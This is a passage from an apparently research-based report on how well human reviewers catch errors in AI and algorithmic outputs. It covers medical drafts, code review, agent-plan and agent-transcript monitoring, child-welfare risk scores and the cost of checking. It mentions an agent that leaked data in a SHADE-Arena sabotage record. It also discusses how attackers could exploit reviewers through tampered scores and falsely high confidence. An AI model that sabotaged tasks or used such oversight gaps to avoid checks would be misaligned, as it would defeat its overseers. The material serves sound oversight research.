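*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a more recent trial, in which doctors were treating real patients. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to a discharge document assembled from standard templates or one drafted by an AI model. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. No errors were planted, so the researchers had to find the ones the model had made.

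Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts (83%). They removed 18 of the 22 (82%) unsupported statements the model had added, but caught only 6 of the 22 (27%) abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. The 95% intervals are roughly 61% to 93% and 13% to 48%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference, even though errors in the same document are not fully independent.

Twenty errors of these two kinds therefore remained after review, about one for every three AI-drafted documents. None of the discrepancies in the final medical records was rated seriously consequential. But with only 58 AI-drafted cases, serious errors could still occur in up to about 5% of such records.

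Both studies suggest that a hospital should check which errors remain after review rather than how much reviewers change. Yesil recommends comparing the model's unedited drafts with the final records. That comparison also needs someone who knows the right answer, because an error the reviewer missed appears in both versions.

### AI-written code

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues planted bugs in programs written by a language model and gave some reviewers CriticGPT, an AI system that pointed out possible faults. According to Shi and colleagues' summary of the results, CriticGPT helped individual reviewers perform better, but a reviewer working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone. The experiment is more than two years old, and models have since become much better at both writing and reviewing code.

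More recent studies of real projects show how much code people review, but not how many bugs they catch. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. It counted a proposed change as reviewed if at least one person other than its author formally reviewed it. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did.

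The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that it came from a few prolific contributors whose changes got little review rather than a general tendency to accept AI-written code without review. For the contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%, compared with about 50% in early 2024, before AI coding agents were in use. At that rate, even perfect reviewers would never see most of the bugs.

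The amount of code to review is also growing. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The median proposed change grew from 35 lines to 61, and the lines each developer changed per month roughly doubled. Developers were no more likely to submit a fix than a new feature after an AI-written change, so there was no clear sign that more bugs were getting through. But the researchers had no access to the company's bug reports, so they couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired new AI-written code or older code.

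### Unsafe plans and suspicious agents

When an agent acts on its own, the reviewer may have to stop it before it does damage. Shi and colleagues tested something close to this with SafeAgentBench, where people decided whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it. For unsafe tasks with detailed plans, panels were right 89.7% of the time working alone, 81.2% with three suggestions and 84.9% with subtasks. The share of dangerous plans that got through therefore rose from about 10% to 19% with suggestions and 15% with subtasks.

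People working alone were much better than Sonnet at spotting these dangers. Among tasks that named specific objects and actions, the panels refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet would have allowed, while Sonnet refused only two that the panels would have allowed. People were also more cautious. They refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only one that they accepted.

Assistance made people more accurate on safe plans but less accurate on unsafe ones. They may simply have become more willing to approve plans, which would be a change in response bias rather than sensitivity.

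The 89.7% also depends on only 11 people, who worked alone on SafeAgentBench and made an average of about 175 judgements each. If several of them were unusually cautious, that alone could produce much of the difference.

Assistance seemed to help with SHADE-Arena, where people read a record of an AI agent's work and judged whether it had behaved suspiciously. Individuals working alone were right 56% of the time (95% interval 45% to 66%), hardly better than guessing. They were right 65% of the time with three suggestions and 69% with subtasks, though the intervals overlap because there were only 106 records. An improvement makes sense because few people can audit a long record of an agent's actions, so they have less to lose by following a model. Bad advice can do more harm when most people already know the answer, such as that a robot shouldn't put metal in a microwave.

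Some answers that the researchers scored as wrong may have been right. For one SHADE-Arena record, people with assistance called the agent suspicious and were marked wrong, but the researchers read the record and found that the agent had leaked data. The answer key seems to record whether the sabotage succeeded, not whether the agent attempted it. An office that tests its reviewers on agent records should decide beforehand which of the two it wants them to report.

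In everyday use, people must also notice that a decision needs their attention. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) notes that some agents let users take control of the browser, but such controls are useful only if people can find the unwanted behaviour. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a preliminary study in which 12 people described how they used AI. They could describe times when they had supervised an agent less closely, but often hadn't realised it at the time. If this is common, reviewers who are asked whether they check an agent's work will overestimate how often they do.

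An attacker can mislead an agent without having access to it. For example, a website can use "dark patterns", designs that trick visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, and these may also trick an agent that browses for its user. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found no earlier work on how well people can oversee agents in these deceptive environments. The SafeAgentBench results are therefore a better guide to catching an agent's own bad plans than to catching an agent that a website has misled.

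### Which errors people miss

A reviewer can catch some errors by comparing the output with information already on the screen. Other errors are omissions, or require the reviewer to know a fact that isn't on the screen. The medical studies only partly support the natural expectation that visible contradictions are the easiest to catch.

| Error | What the reviewer needs to catch it | Share caught |
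|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statement in a discharge document | The child's records, or a memory of the visit | 82% |
| Misspelt medicine name | Close reading | 35% at most |
| Missed signs of a blood clot | An independent assessment of the symptoms | 35% at most |
| Missed ketoacidosis | An independent assessment of the symptoms | 25% |
| Outdated vaccination advice | Current guidance | 35% at most |
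| Wrongly expanded abbreviation | Knowledge of what the abbreviation meant | 27% |

The discharge trial fits the expectation. A doctor who has just treated a child can recognise a statement about something that never happened. A wrong expansion of an abbreviation may be a real medical term that fits the sentence, so it doesn't look wrong unless the doctor considers what the original note meant. The emissions-table experiment by Beck and colleagues showed a similar gap in detection between misspellings and broken rules.

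The patient messages are an exception, because doctors missed the misspelt medicine name about as often as the omissions. People who read for meaning can easily skip over a misspelling. But the experiment had only one example of each error, so the result may reflect that particular misspelling more than misspellings in general.

Omissions are a different problem because everything in the draft may be reasonable. Five of the 20 doctors noticed that a draft giving advice about a stomach bug left out the emergency. The advice reads as a complete reply, so a doctor has to work through the child's symptoms independently to see what is missing.

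Even a careful reviewer may be unable to catch an error without the outside knowledge needed to recognise it. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in which acute-care doctors were willing to act on fabricated research summaries because they were polished and well organised. A summary of a study that never took place can be internally consistent, so a doctor would have to look for the study itself to detect the fabrication.

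*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of a series of short programs and had AI models review them. Some bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a search that stops one step too early. Others were wrong only by the conventions of a particular field, such as an insurance calculation that always divides by 365 when it should use the actual number of days. The models caught anywhere from none to all of the bugs, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. People have not taken the same test, but a programmer who doesn't know the insurance rule would have no reason to object to 365.

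If the housing office used AI to summarise complaints, someone working for the landlord could tamper with a summary so that it left out the two fire-brigade visits, or described a fault as minor when the building code treats it as a serious hazard. A test of whether clerks catch these errors should include several examples of each.

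## Giving reviewers the information and authority to override

Call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, coped well with a software fault that distorted thousands of real risk scores. They could check the records behind a score and were mostly free to disagree with it. Both conditions probably helped, but the study can't show how much.

### A hotline that displayed wrong scores

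When somebody reports suspected neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate the family. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20. One model predicted whether somebody would report a child again, and another predicted whether the county would remove the child from home. The worker saw the highest score either model gave any child in the family. If a child scored 18 or more for removal, the screen labelled the investigation mandatory, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

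The fault was that some database queries feeding the models during a call wrongly returned zero, so a family with a long history could look like a family with none. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish the shown score, which appeared on the screen, from the assessed score, which the tool would have given with the correct data. They analysed 11,802 reports from August 2016 to December 2017, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate and those about families already under investigation.

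When the score shown was 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the reports whose risk it understated, but only around 30% of the others. The workers seem to have chosen well. The county opened a case and offered services after more than half of the investigations into understated reports, compared with 15% of the other investigations.

Workers also declined to investigate some reports that were labeled as mandatory investigations on the screen. They investigated 66% of all reports with that label and 57% of those given it by mistake.

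In a later analysis of 10,946 reports from the same period, De-Arteaga and colleagues counted each kind of error:

| Mandatory label | Shown score too low | Shown score right | Shown score too high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly absent | 3,820 | 1,730 | 2,506 | 8,056 |
| Wrongly missing | 1,682 | 223 | 53 | 1,958 |
| Correctly shown | 333 | 498 | 60 | 891 |
| Wrongly shown | 1 | 7 | 33 | 41 |
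| Total | 5,836 | 2,458 | 2,652 | 10,946 |

(The label could be wrong even when the score was right, because it depended on the removal model alone.)

Only 22% of the scores shown were exactly right, although many of the others were close. The glitch lowered scores more often than it raised them, and it removed the mandatory label from 69% of the reports that should have had it.

### Did the workers correct the scores or ignore them?

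Suppose two families are both shown with a score of 13, but the first should have had an 18 because the query missed a long history. A worker who opens the records will see that history and be more likely to send an investigator to the first family. The worker would do the same if the screen showed no score. The gap between 60% and 30% therefore shows that workers used other information, but not that they noticed anything wrong with the scores. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the glitch lasted until February 2019, about two and a half years after the tool's launch, and that the workers weren't aware of it.

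But the workers didn't simply ignore the tool. Before the launch, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified for the mandatory label. Afterwards they investigated 71%, and the rate was about the same however low the shown score was. Even when the shown removal score was more than 12 points too low, they were as likely to investigate as when they saw the mandatory label. The 58% is the study's closest thing to an unaided baseline, so false low scores did not visibly make the workers' decisions worse than having no tool.

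These figures could still hide some harm, because the glitch did not affect families at random. In the later analysis, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared reports with the same assessed score and found that the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the shown score was too low as when it was correct. If workers had only been correcting for the error, the odds should have been equal. The families whose scores were understated were probably in more trouble than even their assessed scores indicated. Once investigated, they had about 2.8 times the odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened.

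A false low score could therefore have discouraged some investigations of these families without bringing the overall rate down to normal. In the regression, among understated reports that should have had the mandatory label, those that lost it had about 20% lower odds of an investigation than those that kept it. This is weak evidence that the missing label caused the difference, because the reports that lost it may also have differed in other ways.

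The evidence on overstated scores is also weak. Workers clearly resisted them only in the top band, and the 57% for wrong labels is based on few cases. If the first analysis had about as many wrong labels as the second (41), the 95% interval around 57% would be roughly 40% to 70%, which includes the 66% for all labelled reports.

The later analysis suggests some automation bias. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for reports with a wrong label as for comparable reports without one, although the difference was not statistically significant by the researchers' threshold. The two results are compatible, because some workers could follow a wrong label, but fewer than would follow a correct one.

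Many of the errors were also too small to matter. The researchers note that only 10% of cases were off by more than five points, and a worker who sees a 12 instead of a 13 will probably make the same decision. A score of 12 also doesn't correspond to a particular decision, so strictly speaking workers could override only the mandatory label. The study is good evidence that informed people can make sensible decisions when shown a faulty score, but it doesn't measure how often they notice the error.

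### Why the workers did well

De-Arteaga and colleagues offer several reasons. The workers knew what the caller had said, and they had the time and access to check the county's records, which still held the correct history. Many had learned to judge reports before the tool existed. They were also allowed to contradict the tool.

Everyone at the hotline had the call, the records and much the same freedom to disagree, so the data can't show what would have happened if any of these had been missing. The data also can't show whether the call or the records did more to protect families from a false score.

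Cheng and Chouldechova compared senior workers, who had handled at least 300 reports before the tool's launch and 300 after it, with people who started later. The newer workers followed the scores more closely, but the researchers found no evidence that they compensated less well for the glitch. Skill gained before the tool may therefore matter less than the original study suggested. But the newer workers' organisation still had experienced staff, so the result doesn't show what would happen once no one there had worked without the tool.

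The mandatory label is only a partial test of whether freedom to disagree matters. Workers needed approval to refuse a labelled investigation, but the label appeared only when a child's removal score was 18 or more. If workers hesitated to refuse, it could have been because of the approval rule or the alarming score.

The hotline's tool also gave no reasons for its scores. If the screen had listed the model's inputs, workers might have spotted the false zeros and reported them. But they might also have trusted the list and never opened the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise both possibilities but can't tell from their data which is more likely.

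Even people with an independent view may still defer to the AI, as some physicians did in the heart-sound experiment.

### Judges and miscalculated sentences

*Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2012), an older study of Maryland courts, found a different pattern. It examined cases in which people had miscalculated the recommended sentence. No AI was involved, but like the call workers, the judges received an official recommendation that was sometimes wrong and could decide whether to follow it.

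As De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise the results, judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but became more lenient when a recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly too low.

The call workers had more trouble with scores that were too high. Perhaps people look harder at an output when following it could lead to the mistake they fear most. A call worker may worry most about leaving a child in danger, and a judge about imposing an unjustly long sentence. Neither study tested this, and the judges may also have had less information to help them catch a recommendation that was too low.

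Maryland's judges were easier to mislead with recommended sentences that were too low than with ones that were too high, and a defendant's accomplice who lowered a recommendation would be exploiting that. The housing office should therefore measure separately how often clerks reject scores that are too low and scores that are too high, because clerks with the authority to override both may not do so equally often.

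### Later evidence from Colorado

The Allegheny study had no comparison group that worked without scores during the same period, but the randomized trial in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) did. The trial covered 4,681 children in a Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decided which reports to investigate. The teams could see a risk score for a randomly chosen group of families but not for the others.

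The conditions resembled Allegheny's. The teams did not have to consult the score, but they recorded it in at least 73% of cases where it was available. They could look up nearly everything the tool used, and they also knew what the caller had just alleged, which the tool did not take into account. In training, they learned why the allegation matters, for example that a clear allegation of sexual abuse requires an investigation even if the child has no history and therefore a low score.

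Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups. A broader index of harm, which included outcomes such as preventable emergency visits, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a result that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). These reductions did not come from investigating more of the high-scoring children, and the teams' notes suggest that the score helped them focus on the new allegation and on what had changed in the family.

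Grimon and Mills also used the trial's data to estimate what would have happened if the county had required an investigation above a certain score. They conclude that teams free to disagree with the tool probably did better than such a rule would have. They couldn't test this directly because the law and practical obstacles ruled out a group in which the tool decided alone. The trial also didn't test how the teams handled faulty scores, so it supports letting informed people disagree with a working tool but doesn't show how many wrong scores they would reject.

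Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, transcribed such teams' discussions of 207 reports in Douglas County, also in Colorado. Some of the reports came with a risk score, and the teams were supposed to reach a view before looking at it.

The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In both, the team had decided not to investigate and then saw a high score (16 in one case, 20 in the other). Across all the reports, the researchers found no significant association between scores and decisions. A false low score would probably have done little damage in these meetings, but correct scores had little influence either.

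The tool may have had more influence in the randomized trial partly because those teams saw the score before they deliberated. But the two counties also used different versions of the tool, and Eiermann and colleagues recorded their meetings soon after the tool was introduced, so these differences may be the reason instead.

The transcripts also suggest why workers may not report a fault. One worker guessed that a family's score would be 8, but a colleague said it was 15. The worker asked about the family's history, learned that it was "not too bad", and said, "I'm gonna stick with 8". The conversation could have gone the same way if a bug had swapped two families' scores.

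When a score surprised them, the teams usually attributed it to the tool's limitations, such as its dependence on old records. This was often reasonable, but such limitations could explain almost any score. The teams also misunderstood how the tool worked. Some expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the tool didn't use criminal records. People who don't know what goes into a score can't easily tell a limitation from a malfunction.

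### What to check before relying on reviewers

The housing office can use these findings to examine its own system before it counts on clerks to catch false scores.

Someone should first check what clerks can see besides the score. For each input to the model, a clerk should be able to open the original record on a screen that doesn't get its data through the same query as the model. Allegheny's workers had access to the correct history while the model received zeros. If their screen had depended on the faulty query, they would have seen zeros too.

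Clerks also need a source outside the office's systems, in case someone has altered the records. They could phone the tenant or ask the fire brigade for its own log. To find out whether these sources are enough, the office can test how well clerks judge old complaints without a score. Clerks who can't tell dangerous buildings from safe ones without a score have little chance of noticing a false one.

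Next, the office should check whose approval a clerk needs to override a score. Allegheny's workers needed approval to leave a high-scoring family alone, but not to investigate a low-scoring one. Under a similar rule, a clerk could send an inspector without approval despite the landlord's false 4. But if a rival changed a score to 19, the clerk would need a supervisor's permission to skip the inspection, so the rule would help the rival.

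The rule may still be worth having, since a missed hazard is usually worse than a wasted inspection. If the rule stays, the supervisor should look at the file as well as the score. Clerks also need to know that a supervisor won't reverse a sound decision just to match the model. One team in Douglas County worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision "because of the score".

The office should record how often clerks ask for approval and how often they get it. In Allegheny, about a third of the reports labelled mandatory did not lead to an investigation, so the rule evidently allowed disagreement. If the housing clerks almost never ask, they may agree with the scores, or they may find asking too much trouble. Planted errors can help show which is true, especially if the office later asks clerks about the false scores they accepted.

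Finally, clerks need somewhere to report a suspected fault, because an override doesn't show why they disagreed. They could use a separate button to report that the number itself looks wrong and enter the score they expected. The report should go to someone who can open the model's log. Clerks should also have a short list of the model's inputs, so that they don't mistake a fault for one of the model's normal quirks.

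Since Allegheny's workers made good decisions for more than two years without discovering the glitch, the office shouldn't rely on clerks alone to report errors. A program could recalculate each day's scores from the stored records and compare them with what the clerks saw. In Allegheny, this would have found differences in more than three-quarters of the reports. Some differences are harmless because information about a case changes after the first call, so engineers should start with the largest gaps and with inputs that are zero suspiciously often. The comparison would also find the script that turns 17 into 4. But it would miss an attacker who had deleted the fire-brigade visits from the records, because both calculations would use the same false data.

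## Counting the effort of checking and correcting

Clerks who can see the records and have permission to override a score still need time to open a file, and more time to work out the right score if the displayed one looks wrong. This leaves less time for their other work. Even a little extra work can change how often people reject an output.

### When rejecting an output takes extra work

Beck and colleagues measured this with their emissions tables. They recruited 2,784 people online and showed each person ten tables from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly read from it. Everyone marked the figures as correct or incorrect, and a randomly chosen half also had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect.

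The people who had to type a replacement rejected fewer figures. They accepted more of the wrong ones but raised fewer false alarms about the right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. When the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes to AI and other characteristics, the difference in accuracy disappeared, but this group still rejected fewer figures and raised fewer false alarms. In the abstract of the journal version, published in April 2026, Beck and colleagues warn about the accepted errors but don't mention the false alarms. The full results suggest that the extra work made people more reluctant to reject anything without making them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones.

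Avoiding effort may not be the whole explanation. Someone who has to find the right figure looks at the table again and may discover that the AI was right. Others may have suspected an error but accepted the figure because they couldn't find a better one. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

The kind of error affected catch rates much more than the typing did. Catch rates ranged from 82% for misspelt figures to 31% for broken rules, even though every screen showed a summary of the rules. The rate was about 77% for figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. Poor understanding also caused false alarms. In one table the AI's figure was right, but only 21% of people judged it correctly, which required knowing two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

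The researchers offered half of the participants an extra £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%, but accuracy did not improve, perhaps because more effort is of little use to someone who doesn't understand the rule. With a one-in-ten chance of winning, the bonus was worth only 7.5 pence on average, so the result is weak evidence about larger rewards.

The total time people spent had almost no correlation with their accuracy (below 0.04). But when the researchers divided participants into four groups by time and adjusted for other characteristics, slower people were more accurate and caught more errors, though they also raised more false alarms. On average, people spent 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on right ones, so a log of time spent would not have shown which outputs had troubled them.

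Typing one number takes a few seconds. Many workplaces ask for a written justification or a supervisor's approval, which might discourage rejections much more, but this experiment didn't test that.

### When a check is worth the reviewer's time

One way to explain such behaviour is to treat checking as a choice. A check is worth a reviewer's effort when

*chance of an error × cost of missing it > cost of checking*,

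where both costs are the reviewer's own. In the housing office, suppose it takes a clerk four minutes to check a score against the file. A wrong score that gets through costs the clerk an hour of extra work on average, and a check finds 80% of wrong scores. (All of these numbers are invented.) If 10% of scores are wrong, a check saves the clerk 0.10 × 0.80 × 60 = 4.8 minutes on average, which is more than the four minutes it takes.

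| Share of scores that are wrong | Average time a check saves | Does the clerk check? | Wrong scores that get through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8 minutes | Yes | 20 |
| 5% | 2.4 minutes | No | 50 |
| 1% | 0.5 minutes | No | 10 |

Cutting the model's error rate from 10% to 5% more than doubles the number of wrong scores that get through, because the clerk stops checking. The office is better off only once the model is good enough to make up for the lost checks. Real clerks wouldn't all stop checking at the same point, so the change would be more gradual.

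A choice that is reasonable for the clerk can be bad for the tenants. If the office and the tenants lose the equivalent of 100 hours when a hazard is missed, a four-minute check is worthwhile even when only one score in 1,000 is wrong. Holding people responsible for errors brings what they stand to lose closer to what everyone else stands to lose. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) reports interviews in which software practitioners described working harder because they were held responsible. One said, "I need to look through the result line by line".

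The calculation also depends on what the reviewer believes about the error rate, so a long run of good scores should make checking seem less worthwhile. One of Beck's results doesn't fit this account. The first three figures were all correct for one group and all wrong for the other. Seeing three wrong figures should have persuaded people that checking was worthwhile, yet both groups handled the remaining seven about equally well. Perhaps three examples were too few to change what people already believed about AI, or perhaps people examined every table carefully regardless.

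### Less effort when the AI is confident

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tests this more directly. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia as true or false, with the help of GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each was true. The researchers had calibrated the estimates, so that about 80% of statements rated 80% likely were true. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for every right answer plus a chance to win $20.

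People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI put the chance at 50%. The cost model predicts this, but the AI also tended to be more confident about statements that people found easier, which could explain part of the gap.

A second stage helps to separate the two explanations. It showed new participants the AI's estimate for some statements and withheld it for others. Without the estimate, people spent about 48 seconds per statement. Seeing it saved them 7.0 seconds when the estimated chance that the statement was true was above 75%, 4.4 seconds when it was below 25%, and only 1.0 second in between. So people did respond to the AI's confidence, though probably by less than the 40% suggests. Across all statements, the average time fell by about 8%, and the share of statements for which people reported using an outside source fell from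 69% to 63%.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the lost effort reduced the accuracy of people's own judgement, before they took the AI's into account, by only about 0.1 percentage points. The drop was larger, at 2.7 points, for statements that the AI confidently rated false.

Under the cost model, someone who skips a check because the AI is probably right should then accept its answer, but these people often didn't. On statements where the AI's estimate of the chance of truth averaged 81%, always answering "true" would have been right 81% of the time, while participants were right 78% of the time. Where the estimate averaged 24%, always answering "false" would have been right 76% of the time, and participants were right 73% of the time. Participants did improve on the AI when it was unsure, and were right 62% of the time when it put the chance at 50%.

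The main reason was participants' overconfidence in their own judgement, not distrust of the AI. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting people to weight the AI's estimates properly would add only 0.1. An override therefore doesn't prove that anyone checked, because a clerk can save effort by rejecting the score on a hunch without opening the file.

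These confidence estimates came from a working system that nobody had tampered with. An attacker who can replace a score could also display a high confidence beside it, and people would then probably spend less time on the output that most needed checking. The experiment doesn't show how many such outputs they would catch.

The best policy Agarwal and colleagues found was to let the AI decide when it was confident and give people only the statements it was uncertain about. This raised accuracy from 72.3% to 74.9% and cut human time per statement by more than half. But it raises the same concern, because if the housing office did this, no clerk would see a false score that had high confidence.

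Better models strengthen the case for automation on ordinary accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues used the human data from 2024 to estimate accuracy with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. Working alone with web access, the model was right 86.4% of the time. If people saw its estimates and made every decision, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division of labour would leave about 14% of the statements to people and reach 86.7%. These estimates assume that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

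### Watching a system that rarely fails

People can also miss errors without deciding to skip a check. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported that people with several tasks became worse at detecting automation failures if the automation's reliability stayed constant. After about 20 minutes, they detected failures much less often than people whose automation's reliability varied. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or varied.

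The cost model can accommodate this result if it counts whatever the reviewer has to neglect while checking. Glancing at a gauge takes almost no effort when there is nothing else to do, but a clerk answering the phone and working through a queue has to take attention away from both to open a file.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an automated aid with people who did not. In the study, 80 students flew eight simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a map and several gauges. Half of them had an aid that announced events, such as a gauge entering the red zone, and told them which button to press. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The researchers told the students that the aid made mistakes but the gauges and map were always right.

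Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, gives the average results:

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the six events that the aid failed to announce | 59% | 97% |
| Did not follow the six wrong instructions | 35% | Not applicable |
| Responded correctly to the other 88 events | 94% | 82% |
| Responded correctly to all 100 events | 89% | 84% |

In the 1999 paper, the students with the aid did better overall because it worked 88 times out of 100. According to its abstract, people without the aid outperformed those with it, but this was true only when the aid failed. The 97% is slightly inflated because any response to those six events counted as noticing, even a wrong one, whereas the 82% counts only correct responses.

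Across all the events, the aid raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points when it worked and lowered it by about 52 when it failed. If those effects stayed the same, the aid would do more harm than good once it failed on about one event in five. An attacker could do serious damage with just a few well-chosen failures while the overall score still looked good.

The students estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so a belief that it was nearly perfect does not explain why they skipped checks. They also reported working as hard as the students without the aid, which suggests that they weren't simply taking it easy, though they may have had little reason to care about a mistake in a simulation they did for course credit.

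*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, gives attention a central role. It reports that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. If clerks miss errors because their attention is divided, rewarding them for catching errors may help less than giving them time when checking is their only task.

### The burden of checking AI-written work

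A long AI-written report has no single place to look, unlike a gauge that a pilot can read at a glance. In the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh explains why checking such work can take so much effort. People usually know when their own writing is finished, but when they check somebody else's text, they don't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or when they have looked hard enough. They have to correct any error they find and then check the correction, and if they find none, the time can feel wasted.

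Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, report that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. This figure doesn't show how often they did so, because someone who skipped one trivial check counts the same as someone who never checks.

People may also be poor judges of how long AI-assisted work takes. Feigh cites a randomised trial, posted in July 2025, in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI but believed they had been faster. AI tools have improved since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the developers' mistaken belief is still a reason to measure checking time directly instead of asking reviewers to estimate it.

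Sometimes no reasonable amount of time is enough to check everything. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that AI can produce more material than the available people have the attention or expertise to evaluate, especially when the parts depend on each other. Reviewers can't solve this by trying harder. The organisation has to reduce the output, find someone who knows the subject, or accept that some of the work will go unchecked.

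A tool could reduce the effort of checking by showing reviewers where to look. *The Checking Problem* (2026) estimates that a person must review 100% of the output of a tool that doesn't indicate its confidence, because the reviewer can't tell what is safe to skip. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the required share fell to 49%, and errors stayed within the chosen limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tool check its own work lowered the share to 44%, but it took 2.3 times as long and errors exceeded the limit.

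Planners can easily underestimate even the reduced workload. According to *The Checking Problem*, calculations made with hindsight understate the review needed by a factor of about 2.7. An office with 20 wrong scores a month needs time to check far more than 20 files, because nobody knows in advance which ones are wrong. The tool's stated confidence also becomes a target for attackers if people use it to decide which half to skip.

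The effort of checking can also affect who is left to do it. Tate and Yang (2026), in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, worry that expert reviewers will resign and be replaced by junior colleagues who trust AI more and approve its work faster. They ask where the next experts would then come from. Under the cost model, a less skilled reviewer takes longer to check an output and finds fewer errors, so checking is worth the effort less often. Reviewers could then check less and get less practice, which would reduce their skill further.

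This spiral is plausible, but Tate and Yang present it as a concern, not a measured result. In Allegheny County, workers who had little or no experience without the tool were not noticeably worse at compensating for its faulty scores. An office could check whether clerks are losing skill by having them judge a few old complaints without a score each year and comparing the results over time.

### Should different people find and repair errors?

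Finding an error and correcting it can take different amounts of work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) notes that knowing whether an output is correct doesn't tell you what the correct output is. A clerk may see within a minute that a 4 can't be right for a building with two fire-brigade visits, then need 15 minutes to decide between 14 and 17, which determines whether an inspector goes.

When errors take time to correct, people may be less willing to look for them. In the example above, a check saved the clerk 4.8 minutes on average when 10% of scores were wrong. If correcting each wrong score takes the clerk 15 minutes, finding one saves 45 minutes instead of 60. The average saving falls to 0.10 × 0.80 × 45 = 3.6 minutes, which is less than the four minutes a check takes, so the clerk stops checking.

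Beck and colleagues therefore suggest having one group judge whether each output is correct and another group fix the outputs that the first rejects. The first group would then have no reason to accept a doubtful output just to avoid the work of replacing it.

The experiment did not test such pairs, but half of the participants did the first reviewer's job, since they could reject a figure without replacing it. They caught more errors than the other half but also raised more false alarms, and they were no more accurate overall. The proposal would therefore improve accuracy only if the second reviewer recognised the false alarms and restored the right answers.

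That could take a lot of time when errors are rare. Suppose a clerk who no longer has to supply a replacement catches 70% of altered scores instead of 60%, but also wrongly flags 15% of sound scores instead of 10%. (These numbers are invented too, and they leave the clerk's ability to tell altered scores from sound ones almost unchanged.) Among 10,000 scores with 10 altered ones, the first clerk would catch seven instead of six, but would send the second clerk about 500 more sound scores. If each takes ten minutes to check, the office would spend about 83 more hours to catch one more altered score. It might spend that time on reports of gas leaks but not on reports of broken door handles.

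A second reviewer also has to read evidence the first has already read. For many errors, dividing the work between them would save nothing. Someone who notices that a figure comes from the wrong year has probably already found the figure for the right year, and copying it takes seconds. If clerks can see the model's log, replacing the 4 with 17 is just as quick. Dividing the work makes more sense when correcting an output takes much longer than rejecting it, as when a doctor has to rewrite a discharge document, or when the correction needs expertise the first reviewer lacks.

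The number of people who would otherwise have to do the same check also matters. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper on AI-written study materials, distinguishes how much checking a text needs from who has to do it. If a university releases unchecked material, every student has to look for the errors, and weaker students are least able to find them. One expert could correct the text once for everybody. Each of the housing office's scores, however, concerns a single building and usually needs only one clerk to check it.

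The second reviewer would see only rejected outputs, so errors the first reviewer accepted would still get through. The second reviewer might also assume that every rejected output is wrong and "correct" some that were right. To test for this, the office could compare pairs of clerks with single clerks who do both jobs, using the same planted errors. It should count the correct final answers and everyone's total working time, because a pair that catches more errors in twice the time may do no better than two clerks who each check half as many files.

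## Choosing measures to raise the catch rate

Besides dividing the work, an office can try to improve each check by warning clerks about errors, publishing the model's accuracy, changing how scores are labelled or explained, or choosing different clerks. Any of these could raise the catch rate by making clerks reject more outputs of every kind, so it also matters how often they reject sound ones.

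### Warning reviewers about errors

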